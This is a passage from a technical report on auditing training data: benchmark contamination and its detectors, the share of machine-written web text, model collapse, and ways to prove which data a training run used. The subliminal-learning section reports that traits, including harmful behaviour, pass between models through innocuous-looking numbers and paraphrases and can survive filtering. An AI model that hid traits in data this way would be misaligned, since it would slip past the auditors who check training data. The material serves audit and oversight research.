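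The CodeForces figure is less certain. The judge had up to 234,000 pairs to compare (468 problems, each with 100 candidates from each of five datasets), and the team confirmed 1,150 of them, or about 0.5%, as duplicates. If 0.2% of all pairs were false positives that survived the recheck, about 470 of the 1,150 would be wrong, and the hand-labelled sample is far too small to rule that out. In 63% of the confirmed pairs, the problems had different statements and shared only the algorithm that solves them, which is the kind of match people are most likely to dispute.

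The team then ran published filters on the confirmed pairs to see how many each would have removed.

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (50 characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 (13-grams) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3 (full procedure) | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (full procedure) | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

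Ettinger and colleagues had filtered part of the data before the search, which probably explains a little of this. The filtering may have removed some of the pairs that are easiest to catch. Even so, filters that compare wording can't remove rewordings.

The search also found a much simpler leak. ZebraLogic is a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, and Ettinger and colleagues report Olmo 3's score on it. At least 49.5% of its test puzzles were in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data word for word. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. An ordinary n-gram check should have caught these copies if it had been applied to ZebraLogic.

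The leak's effect on the score is uncertain. Olmo 3's accuracy on ZebraLogic rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think training on the test puzzles probably caused the rise. But accuracy had risen more, from 18% to 28.4%, in the previous training stage, where they found no copies of the puzzles.

### What duplicates do to scores

The team measured the effect directly by splitting benchmarks in half, training Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half and testing it on both. The clearest result came from MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries that a program generates from logical outlines. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, whether the training items were exact copies or new stories written from the same outlines. Training on texts that were only similar to the mysteries made almost no difference. Claude Opus 4.5 had written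 the worked solutions for the training items. The gains were about five points smaller when a weaker model wrote them, so Olmo 3 was probably also learning how a stronger model solves such mysteries.

Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. Exact copies of half of MBPP raised accuracy by 16.6 points on that half but only 2.4 points on the other half. Semantic duplicates raised it by 8.7 and 7.2 points, respectively. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one type lowered accuracy by more than eight points.

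A second experiment used a more realistic proportion of duplicates. About 40% of the MBPP candidates in the top 0.1% were duplicates, so the team estimated that each test item has about four duplicates per 10,000 training examples. They took 10,000 ordinary post-training examples and replaced 500 of them with semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each. The table shows accuracy on the other 125 mysteries after ten passes over the data.

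| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates therefore added 10 to 11 points on mysteries that the models hadn't trained on. With Olmo 3, duplicates gave no gain after five passes, and about half of the final gap arose because the model without duplicates got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

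The rate of duplicates used in the experiment may also not have been realistic. It comes from MBPP, and the team found no duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched, so the experiment doesn't show that Olmo 3's published MuSR score is too high. Even for MBPP, the rate may be too high. If each of the 257 MBPP test exercises had its own four duplicates per 10,000 examples, the duplicates would make up about 10% of the training data. That is hard to believe unless many training examples each duplicate several exercises. In the MuSR experiment, no training example counted as a duplicate of more than one question, so one in every 20 was a murder mystery of the kind on the test.

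Spiesberger and colleagues call the gains "shallow generalization", meaning that they extend to unseen questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Their evidence that the gains don't extend to related benchmarks is weak. For MuSR, the related benchmark was TrueDetective, on which Olmo 3 scored 28% when guessing would give about 24%. A test that hard might not show a real improvement in reasoning. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, they used ARC-Challenge, which consists of science questions. The best-matched pair was MBPP and HumanEval, both sets of Python problems, and there the gains did carry over. HumanEval accuracy rose from 55.3% to 67.0%.

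### Testing for a preferred order

Outsiders who can't search the corpus can use the fact that a benchmark is a file with its questions in a particular order. If that order is random, a model that never trained on the file has no reason to prefer it. Oren and colleagues turned this into a test. The tester joins all the questions into one long text in the published order and records its log-likelihood, then does the same for many random shuffles. The p-value is

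p = (shuffles with a higher log-likelihood + 1) / (all shuffles + 1)

If the published order scores higher than all of 999 shuffles, the p-value is 1/1,000. Unlike most membership tests, this one has a known false-positive rate and needs no comparison documents.

A very small p-value would take an impractical number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also describe a faster version. It cuts the benchmark into about 50 pieces, compares each piece's published order with the average of its shuffles, and combines the results in a t-test.

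They planted ten test sets in the training data of a 1.4-billion-parameter model, then tried both versions on it. Neither version detected any of the three sets that appeared once. The faster version gave p-values below one in ten billion for all seven sets that appeared ten times or more. In further runs, detection became fairly reliable at about four copies. They also tested public models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on ARC-Easy, which is borderline after allowing for the number of tests.

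The test fails if the published order isn't random. If questions are numbered, or similar questions are placed next to each other, a model can assign that order a higher probability without having seen it. Oren and colleagues suspected this in at least 14 of the subject files that make up MMLU. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral and reported contamination with several multilingual benchmarks. One of these was XQuAD, which groups several questions about the same passage together, so that result could be a false positive.

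The order test also detects only copies that keep the file's original order. It would miss questions scattered over many web pages, and it can't detect semantic duplicates.

### Testing whether examples help

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) introduced CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), a method that doesn't depend on order. The tester records the model's average log-likelihood for a question on its own, then puts another question from the same benchmark in front of it and measures again. If the benchmark is unfamiliar, the extra question usually raises the log-likelihood, because it shows the model the format and vocabulary. If the model has already learned these in training, the extra question adds little and may disrupt what the model has memorised. The CoDeC score is the share of questions for which the log-likelihood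 falls.

Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning. Most datasets that a model hadn't trained on scored below 20%, but some reached 60%. CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.9%. However, this comparison was easier than a real audit because the two groups differed in more than whether the model had trained on them. The training datasets were parts of large corpora such as the Pile, while the unseen ones included benchmarks, news and websites from after the models' training. In a better-controlled experiment, fine-tuning models on chosen datasets raised every score above 90%.

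CoDeC can detect training on altered copies, which the order test can't. But fine-tuning on part of MMLU also raised the CoDeC score for MMLU questions the model hadn't seen. A high score therefore doesn't show that the test questions themselves leaked, and Zawalski and colleagues say it doesn't prove the dataset was in the corpus.

### How often detectors are right

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested CoDeC and two forms of dataset inference on 25 models. The methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 evaluations (60%). The table covers two of the paper's tasks, in which the training data are public. The last row is an added comparison.

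| Method | Right on parts of the Pile | Right on OLMo 2 and three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference with real comparison texts | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 |
| Dataset inference with synthetic comparison texts | 12 of 32 | 13 of 18 |
| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 |
| Always answering "not trained on this" | 16 of 32 | 15 of 18 |

Ordinary dataset inference, the method of Maini and colleagues, needs unseen comparison texts of the same kind. It worked well on random splits of the Pile, which meet this condition. For the benchmarks, the team compared the published training questions with the test questions. The method falsely indicated that all three sizes of OLMo 2 had trained on the training questions of MMLU and of DROP, another reading test. The two sets of questions probably differ in style or difficulty, and that difference produced the false positives. The method also missed real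 cases, including every medical model that had trained on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

The second method trains a small model to generate comparison texts, so no real ones are needed. When trained on only 2,000 documents, the small model produced poor imitations. A classifier that used no information from the audited model could distinguish them from the real texts with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, and this difference hid any evidence that the audited model had been trained on the real texts. With imitations from a generator trained on far more data, the method got 23 of 32 right instead of 12. Most benchmarks are too small to supply that much text.

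CoDeC flagged every part of the Pile, including held-out parts that the models hadn't trained on. It can suggest that a model is familiar with a type of data, but it can't show which questions the model saw. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend using it to compare many models on one dataset and look for outliers.

None of these methods can show that a model is uncontaminated. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, presented at ICLR 2026, finds that later training can make most detectors perform about as well as random guessing.

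### Writing new questions

A tester can also check for leaks by giving the model new questions. These may be old questions with different names and numbers, or problems published after the model's training data ended. A model that has memorised the original test should do worse on them. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, cites sharp drops in the scores of DeepSeek models and GPT-4o on programming problems from the LeetCode website published after the models' release or cutoff dates.

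Small sets of new questions give noisy results. Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 old questions and 72% of 500 new ones. The margin of error on the difference is about five points, so the eight-point drop is probably real. With only 100 new questions, the margin would be more than nine points, and the same drop could be due to chance.

The new questions may also just be harder. Comparing models with different cutoff dates helps rule this out. If each model's score falls at its own cutoff, a change in difficulty can't easily explain the pattern.

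Testing a model on new questions in the old format can fail to reveal contamination by semantic duplicates. In the MuSR experiments, accuracy rose about as much on mysteries the model hadn't trained on as on those it had, so a tester who generated new mysteries with the same program would probably find no drop in accuracy.

### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how these problems can affect a prominent benchmark. It has 500 tasks, each based on a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 after engineers checked the tasks, and developers widely used it when announcing new models.

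In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised others to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is faulty tasks. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), so at least 16% of the benchmark is faulty. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the task never mentioned. Epoch AI, a research group that labels the benchmark "Flawed", had previously estimated an error rate of 5–10%.

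The second reason is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, using varied prompts, while other models checked for leaked answers and for hints that gave too much away. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash could do so when given only a task's identification number. This is strong evidence that the models had trained on some of the material. But OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks this worked for, so we can't tell from this result how much contamination raised the scores. The leak is hard to avoid because the bug reports and fixes are in public code that developers want to train on. Brand and Denain, who reviewed the benchmark for Epoch AI, rate its contamination risk as high.

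Contamination helps a model more on faulty tasks, because a model that remembers the original fix may know the function name that the task leaves out. OpenAI described the 82 faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. By September 2026, the best model had scored 97%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. If Vals AI used all 500 tasks with their original tests, that model failed 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. In that case, either it had learned the missing details in training or those tasks were easier than OpenAI thought.

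OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same probing had found fewer and milder leaks in SWE-bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

### What developers should report

A developer's claim that it "decontaminated" its data means little without details. A useful report would name the benchmarks the developer checked for, the training stages it searched, the matching rule it used, and how many items it found. Because the Olmo 3 team published its procedure and its data, outsiders could discover that the decontamination had missed half of ZebraLogic.

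Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every published ranking should come with audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, leakage checks and a second score on a cleaner subset of the questions. The second score helps show how much a leak has inflated the first. If a model scores 85% overall and 84% on questions with no known duplicate, the leak has had little effect, provided the two groups are equally difficult. *Large Language Models* also advises readers to ask for the benchmark's version, the dates of its problems, the model's training cutoff and its score on later problems.

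For semantic duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting the score on a related benchmark that isn't so hard that the model is close to guessing. If only the main score rises, the model may have learned the test's format more than the skill.

Benchmark writers can also help. OpenAI suggests putting tests behind a password and marking them with canary strings so that developers can filter them out. Oren and colleagues ask benchmark writers to shuffle their questions before publication and to state that they did. Any outsider with access to token probabilities could then run the order test with a valid false-positive rate.

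## What can be shown about text that models wrote?

Some of the machine-written text in a training corpus is there on purpose, like the 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web pages made for Trinity Large, and the people who generated it can record how. The rest arrives in web crawls, unlabeled and mixed with ordinary pages, so measuring how much there is requires detectors.

### How much of the web did models write?

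In 2022, Europol expected AI to generate 90% of online content by 2026. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from 10% to about half, mainly because they count different pages.

Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports a study by the search-marketing firm Graphite, which ran a detector on 65,000 pages published since 2020. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam et al., 2026) sampled the Internet Archive's oldest copies of English pages and tested the longest paragraph of each. Both studies measure newly published pages. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith et al., 2026) took 10,000 random English pages from a single crawl, which includes many pages older than ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues also measured whole crawls, in all languages, using the stratified sample described earlier.

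| Source | Pages counted | Detector | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | New articles, since November 2024 | Surfer | About half |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | Pangram v3 | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | Open Pangram | 35% |
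| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The English-only pages among these | The same two | 33% |

The two 35% figures agree less closely than they seem to. According to Pew Research Center, only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date, and those pages are not a random subset of the web.

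The gap between 10% and 33% for English pages is harder to explain, because the two estimates are a month apart and use the same main detector. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text and corrected upward for AI text that the detectors missed. They estimate that without these steps the detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages, still more than 10%. Different cut-offs for flagging a page as AI text probably explain some of the rest. Bestvater and colleagues chose a cut-off to match the results of Pangram's commercial detector, and that cut-off flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues' cut-off flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022.

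### How often the detectors are wrong

Visokay and colleagues measured how often each of two detectors of AI-written text, Open Pangram and Binoculars, was wrong. Open Pangram is a small language model that its developer fine-tuned on labelled examples of human, AI-edited and AI-written text. Binoculars, which needs no labelled examples, uses two language models to measure whether a text is unusually predictable, as machine-written text tends to be.

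| Test | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Old English pages wrongly flagged | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Old bilingual pages (English and another language) wrongly flagged | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| AI-written English benchmark texts caught | 72.0% | 72.7% |
| English texts co-written with a model caught | 94.2% | 34.1% |
| AI-written non-English benchmark texts caught | 36.3% | 15.1% |

The team had set open Pangram's cut-off to give a false-positive rate of 1% on human-written benchmark texts, but the rate on real web pages was several times higher. To confirm that the flags on old pages were mistakes, the team also ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 of those pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the open version had flagged.

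Detectors can agree on the overall share of machine-written pages while disagreeing about which pages those are. Pew Research Center compared the open version of Pangram with the commercial one on 62,370 pages. The two versions agreed on 96% of pages, mostly pages that neither flagged. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.61. If both versions flagged about the same number of pages, these figures imply that each flagged about 5%, and that both flagged fewer than half of the pages that at least one flagged.

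### Why the share is hard to bound

Web crawls from before 2022 can be used to measure how often a detector flags human writing. Nobody has a large set of recent web pages with known authorship, so a rise in flags could mean more AI text or more false alarms. If a detector flags 25% of English pages, and has a false-positive rate of 4.5% and a sensitivity of 72%, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an estimate that 30% of the pages are AI text. If the detector catches 90% of today's AI text instead, the estimate falls to 24%. If the false-positive rate has also doubled, to 9%, it falls to 20%.

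Visokay and colleagues assumed that each detector's error rates changed only once, after 2021. In fifteen versions of their model with this assumption and a trend over time, the estimated share for August 2026 ranged from 22.3% to 24.2%. When they held the error rates fixed throughout, the estimate was 27.7%, but the model fitted the data much worse. In a pilot on a subsample, they instead let the false-positive rate drift gradually. The estimate then ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed, and they could not tell from the data which assumption was right. The published interval of 22.9% to 24.4% is therefore much too narrow for someone who doubts that the error rates changed only once.

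Disagreement between the two detectors is another reason to doubt the estimate. Binoculars caught between 34% and 73% of the AI text in benchmarks but flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent web pages that open Pangram flagged. Either Binoculars works far less well on web pages or many of open Pangram's flags are wrong. The team's model assigns Binoculars a very low sensitivity, so the estimate depends mostly on open Pangram.

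The trend and the differences between types of site are more certain than the overall share of model-written text. In all fifteen versions, .com pages had the highest share (about 30%) and .edu and .gov pages the lowest (about 6%). The overall share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. For a single page, a crawl date before 2022 is much better evidence of human authorship than a detector's score.

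### Model collapse

Developers worry about unmarked machine text partly because of a 2024 paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the one before it. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced repetitive nonsense.

Rare content disappears because of sampling. If a phrase has a probability of one in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 phrases will lack it 37% of the time. A model trained only on a sample without the phrase is unlikely to produce it, and so are later models trained on its output.

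How far the errors build up depends on whether new data replace the old or join them. Gerstgrasser and colleagues made this point in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), and a toy example shows why. Suppose a "model" is just the average of its training data, and each generation draws 100 new values around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The first model, trained on 100 real values, has a typical error of 0.1. If each later model trains only on the newest 100 values, the errors add up:

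variance after t generations = t / 100

After 100 generations, the typical error is 1.0, ten times the original. If every model trains on all the values so far, the new ones make up only 1/t of the data in generation t, and their error shrinks accordingly:

variance after t generations = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²) / 100

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the typical error stays below 0.13 however many generations follow.

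The web is closer to the second case, because Common Crawl keeps its old crawls and developers can still use them. But the bound depends on the training set growing with every generation. A developer who trains on a fixed number of tokens has to leave some text out, and that could be the older text. Dolezal and colleagues add that it is still unknown whether collapse happens when models train on text from many different models instead of their own. They found less variety among machine-written pages, whose average similarity in meaning was 33% higher than that of other pages. They found no significant link between the share of AI text and factual errors.

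Checking the outputs before training on them also helps. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues studied two tasks, computing the eigenvalues of matrices and summarising news, in which training on generated data made models worse. Selecting the outputs with a verifier prevented the decline, even when the verifier made mistakes. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses what happens over many rounds in a simple statistical model. Verified data help at first, but repeated training eventually pulls the model towards the assumptions built into the verifier, so a biased verifier limits the gains.

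### What a program can check exactly

An ordinary program can verify some synthetic data. A developer can run generated code against a set of tests and keep only the code that passes. Passing shows only that the code gave the required outputs for the tested inputs. For example, if a function should return the larger of two numbers, and the tests require 3 for the inputs 2 and 3, and 5 for the inputs 1 and 5, a function that always returns its second input passes both tests. Tests can also reject correct code, as OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

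Mathematical proofs allow a stronger check. In a formal language such as Lean, a small program confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, so no inputs are left untested. This doesn't show that the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, subtracting 3 from 2 in Lean gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a correctly proved theorem about subtraction may not be the one its author wanted. A statement with contradictory assumptions is also easy to prove, but useless.

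Passing such a check doesn't show where the code or proof came from. A model may have copied a correct program from a repository whose licence forbids the use, or reproduced the answer to a test question.

No program can decide exactly whether a rephrased web page keeps the meaning of the original, or whether an explanation is clear, so developers usually use another model to judge. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used an unusually strict version of this check in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase sentences and GPT-4o-mini score each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, then discarded everything that scored 0.95 or less. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, rejected only about 2% of the accepted paraphrases it rechecked, but no human annotators measured the paraphrases' faithfulness.

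A second judge adds less assurance if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. In tests by Visokay and colleagues, Pangram's commercial detector missed 36% of the AI-written texts that the open version had missed, but only 4% of those that the open version had caught. Two judges from one developer may also make the same mistakes.

### What a generation log should hold

People often can't tell from the finished text how good it is or where it came from, so developers should keep a log of how they generated it. A useful log would contain at least five things.

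| Entry | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, with a checksum of the weights if possible | Test the model that wrote the text |
| Full prompts, including standing instructions and source texts | See what the model was told to do and what it worked from |
| Sampling settings and random seeds | Try to generate the same text again |
| Filters, judge models and cut-offs, in order | Apply the same filters and measure their errors |
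| Rejected outputs, or at least their number | Work out how much the filters changed the data |

The last entry is easy to overlook. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If a model gets 80% of 10,000 problems right, the checker accepts 8,000 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, so about 0.25% of the resulting dataset is wrong. If the problems are harder and the model gets only 5% right, the same checker accepts 500 correct answers and 95 wrong ones, so about 16% of the dataset is wrong. An auditor who sees only the accepted answers can't tell which error rate to expect.

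Rerunning a model with the same seed may not produce the same text, because small numerical differences between machines can change a word and then everything after it. A rerun is also impossible if a company withdraws a model that it offered only as an online service. The log should therefore include the outputs as well as the recipe. In public disclosures such as the European form, developers have to give little more than the name of the generating model.

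If there is no log, an outsider can sometimes find traces of machine rewriting in the trained model. In *Refinement Provenance Inference*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on maths and coding problems after another model had reworded about half of the questions. They then trained a classifier to tell whether a fine-tuned model had seen the original question or the reworded one, using the probabilities that the model gave to the correct answer. They report that this worked well, even when a different model had done the rewording. But they assume that the auditor knows the problem was in the training data and has the model from which the fine-tuning started. An outsider investigating a commercial model usually has neither that knowledge nor the starting model.

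### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The strongest argument for recording which model generated a text comes from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output that is unrelated to that trait. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a standing instruction saying that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that mentioned the trait and fine-tuned a "student" on the numbers. The student was a copy of the same original model, without the instruction. After fine-tuning, the share of its answers that named owls as its favourite animal rose by 48 percentage points. In another experiment, a teacher trained to behave harmfully passed that behaviour on through numbers, even after the team had removed numbers with negative associations.

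Their explanation depends on the two models starting from the same weights. Suppose training moves the teacher's weights a small distance in some direction d. Its outputs then change by about Jd, where J is a matrix describing how the outputs respond to each weight. A student that starts from the same weights and takes a small step towards imitating those outputs moves in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between the two movements is

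d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so the student either moves partly in the teacher's direction or, if the outputs contain no trace of the change, moves neither towards nor away from it. This holds whatever the subject of the text. The argument fails for a student with different starting weights, because the same change in weights may have a different effect in another model. Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models with different origins, which fits this explanation.

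The argument covers only small steps and gives no estimate of how large the effect will be. It also applies less directly to the owl experiment, where an instruction changed the teacher's behaviour but not its weights.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether a preference could also pass through ordinary sentences with a fixed meaning. They told teacher models to love a particular animal, then had them paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects such as microscopes. They trained each student on 10,000 paraphrases that passed the filters, and a control on paraphrases from a teacher without that instruction.

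| Animal | Increase in preference over the control (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | below 0.001 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | below 0.001 |
| Owl | 3.6 | 0.131 |
| Elephant | 2.6 | 0.002 |
| Wolf | 2.1 | 0.026 |

The wolf result is weak after allowing for five tests, but the first two are hard to explain by chance. In a second experiment, the sentences insulted the animal that the teacher loved. Preference still rose by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. The control teacher's paraphrases of the same insults made no significant difference, so mentioning dolphins alone can't explain the result. According to the second judge and a manual check, the teacher had softened or reversed the insult in 0.3% of the accepted dolphin paraphrases.

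The judges may have missed subtler differences in meaning. The teacher and student were also the same model throughout, and the trait tested was a favourite animal, which is very different from a dangerous trait.

### Does the effect depend on how the student is trained?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices to each weight matrix. The width of these thinner matrices is called the rank. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, a LoRA of rank 8 trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

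They repeated the number-sequence experiment on open models at many ranks. The table shows how often a student based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 named the wolf. Before training, it did so 8.9% of the time. The training examples all began with Qwen's usual system prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen and a helpful assistant.

| LoRA rank | Tested with the same system prompt | Tested with no system prompt |
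|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 10.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The preference was strongest at middle LoRA ranks. It disappeared when the team trained all the weights, and mostly disappeared when they left out the system prompt. The student had apparently tied what it learned to words that appeared in every training example. Switching off the LoRA weights at the word "Qwen" alone removed most of the effect.

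These results don't contradict the paraphrase experiments. Gisler and colleagues trained their students through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service trains models, so outsiders can't tell whether it uses LoRA. Nief and colleagues tested number sequences on fairly small models and did not try paraphrases. Their result is good evidence against a large effect in pretraining, which updates all the weights. It is less reassuring about fine-tuning, where LoRA is common and a developer may well use the same system prompt in training and in the finished product. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that a related effect persisted after the data was filtered.

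Even if the effect is rare, it shows that an auditor who only inspects synthetic text can miss something they would find if they knew how the generator was trained and prompted. Someone who read all 10,000 paraphrases about microscopes and software would probably find nothing wrong with them, but a generation log would show that the teacher had been told to love dolphins. If the preference came from the teacher's own training, the logged prompts would not reveal it, but an auditor who knew the exact model version could ask that model for its favourite animal. Such questions would only uncover traits that someone thought to ask about.

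## Can a developer prove which data a training run used?

A generation log, like any other record of training data, is useful only if it describes the data the developer used. A developer who trained a model on pirated novels could delete them from a copy of the corpus and give that copy to an auditor. The auditor could search every document without finding a novel, and tests on the model might well miss them too. To rule this out, the auditor needs a way to link the files to the run that produced the model.

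### Fixing the files in advance

The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a kind of checksum. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash, so a developer who publishes a file's hash can't substitute another file later.

A Merkle tree does the same for a whole corpus. For four files, A, B, C and D, the developer calculates:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Files | a = hash(A), b = hash(B), c = hash(C), d = hash(D) |
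| Pairs | ab = hash(a, b), cd = hash(c, d) |
| Root | hash(ab, cd) |

The developer publishes only the root. Changing one comma in C would change c, cd and the root. To prove that C is in the corpus, the developer gives the auditor C, d and ab. The auditor hashes C to get c, combines it with d to get cd, combines that with ab, and compares the result with the published root. The auditor doesn't need to see the other three files. For the 3.87 billion documents in Dolma 3 Mix, such a proof would take 32 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

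If the hashes in the bottom row are sorted, the developer can also prove that a file is absent by showing the two neighbouring hashes between which the file's hash would fall. But this rules out only exact copies, since adding one space to a novel changes its hash.

A published root shows that the developer had settled on certain files by a certain date, but not that anyone trained a model on them.

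### Signed records and secure hardware

A signed record can link the training data to the model's weights. The developer declares that a particular program took in the corpus with a given root and produced weights with a given hash, then signs the declaration with a private key. Two existing software-security systems handle such records. in-toto collects them for each step of production and lets a project's owner specify who may carry out each step and in what order. Sigstore issues signing credentials and keeps a public log. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose using both to tie a model's data, code and settings to the exact bytes of its weights, though they have not yet tested the idea.

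A signature shows who made a declaration and that nobody has altered it since. A dishonest developer can still sign a false declaration that names the clean corpus, so signatures alone mainly protect against outsiders, such as a hacker who swaps a file in storage.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system from Intel that requires less trust in the developer. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator can't normally read or change. The processor hashes the software in that area at the start and signs a report of the hash with its own key. Software inside the area also hashes the inputs and outputs of each step. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so an auditor can trace finished weights back through training to the original data. The records go into an append-only log, built as a Merkle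 tree so that later changes would be detectable.

The auditor still has to read the training program, because a developer could write a program that hashes the clean corpus and then trains on different data. The signed report would contain that program's hash, but the hash helps only if the auditor can compare it with the hash of a program they have reviewed.

Atlas added less than 8% to training time in preliminary tests. The team tested it on BERT, a small language model from 2018, and on text-ranking models built from 2-billion-parameter base models. The ranking models ran on ordinary Intel processors. Large models train on GPUs, and the paper describes supporting GPU attestation as a remaining difficulty.

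Most systems of this kind also fail to detect some tampering during a run. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the signed report describes the software as it was at the start, plus some hashes. Common machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch have had security flaws, and an attacker who exploited one could replace a model's weights after the program had hashed them without changing the report. The same attack should work on training data.

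Their remedy, EVOLVE, sends nearly every write to memory through a small monitoring program, which records whether anything other than the requested operation changed the output. On average, requests took 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. But they tested EVOLVE on models answering requests, not on training, and the largest model was 29 megabytes. The monitor also can't observe writes on a GPU.

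Physical attacks are also a concern, because the developer being audited may own the machine. Atlas and EVOLVE both exclude these attacks from their threat models. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, *TEE.fail*, on breaking trusted execution environments by intercepting traffic to the memory chips.

### Checking the run itself

An auditor who doesn't want to rely on special hardware could repeat the whole training run, but that would take as much compute as the original. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a protocol that takes less compute, called Proof-of-Training-Data. The developer gives the auditor a transcript containing the data, the code and settings, and copies of the weights saved at intervals. The auditor checks that the transcript is genuine.

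The first safeguard applies before training starts. The developer hashes every document, joins the hashes together with a random number, and hashes the result to get a seed:

seed = hash(hash(document 1), hash(document 2), …, random number)

The seed is derived from the documents, and it determines both the starting weights and the order of the documents. Without this rule, a developer could start a fake run close to the final weights, or design documents that push the weights in a chosen direction. Changing a single bit of one document gives a new seed, and so different starting weights and a completely different order, which prevents a forger from designing documents for particular weights. The rule should also block the forged training logs of Kong and colleagues, who needed to choose their substitute batches freely.

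The second safeguard is to re-run some of the segments between saved copies. The re-run weights never match exactly, so the auditor measures the gap relative to how far the weights moved:

error = distance between the reported and re-run weights / average distance that the two runs moved from the segment's start

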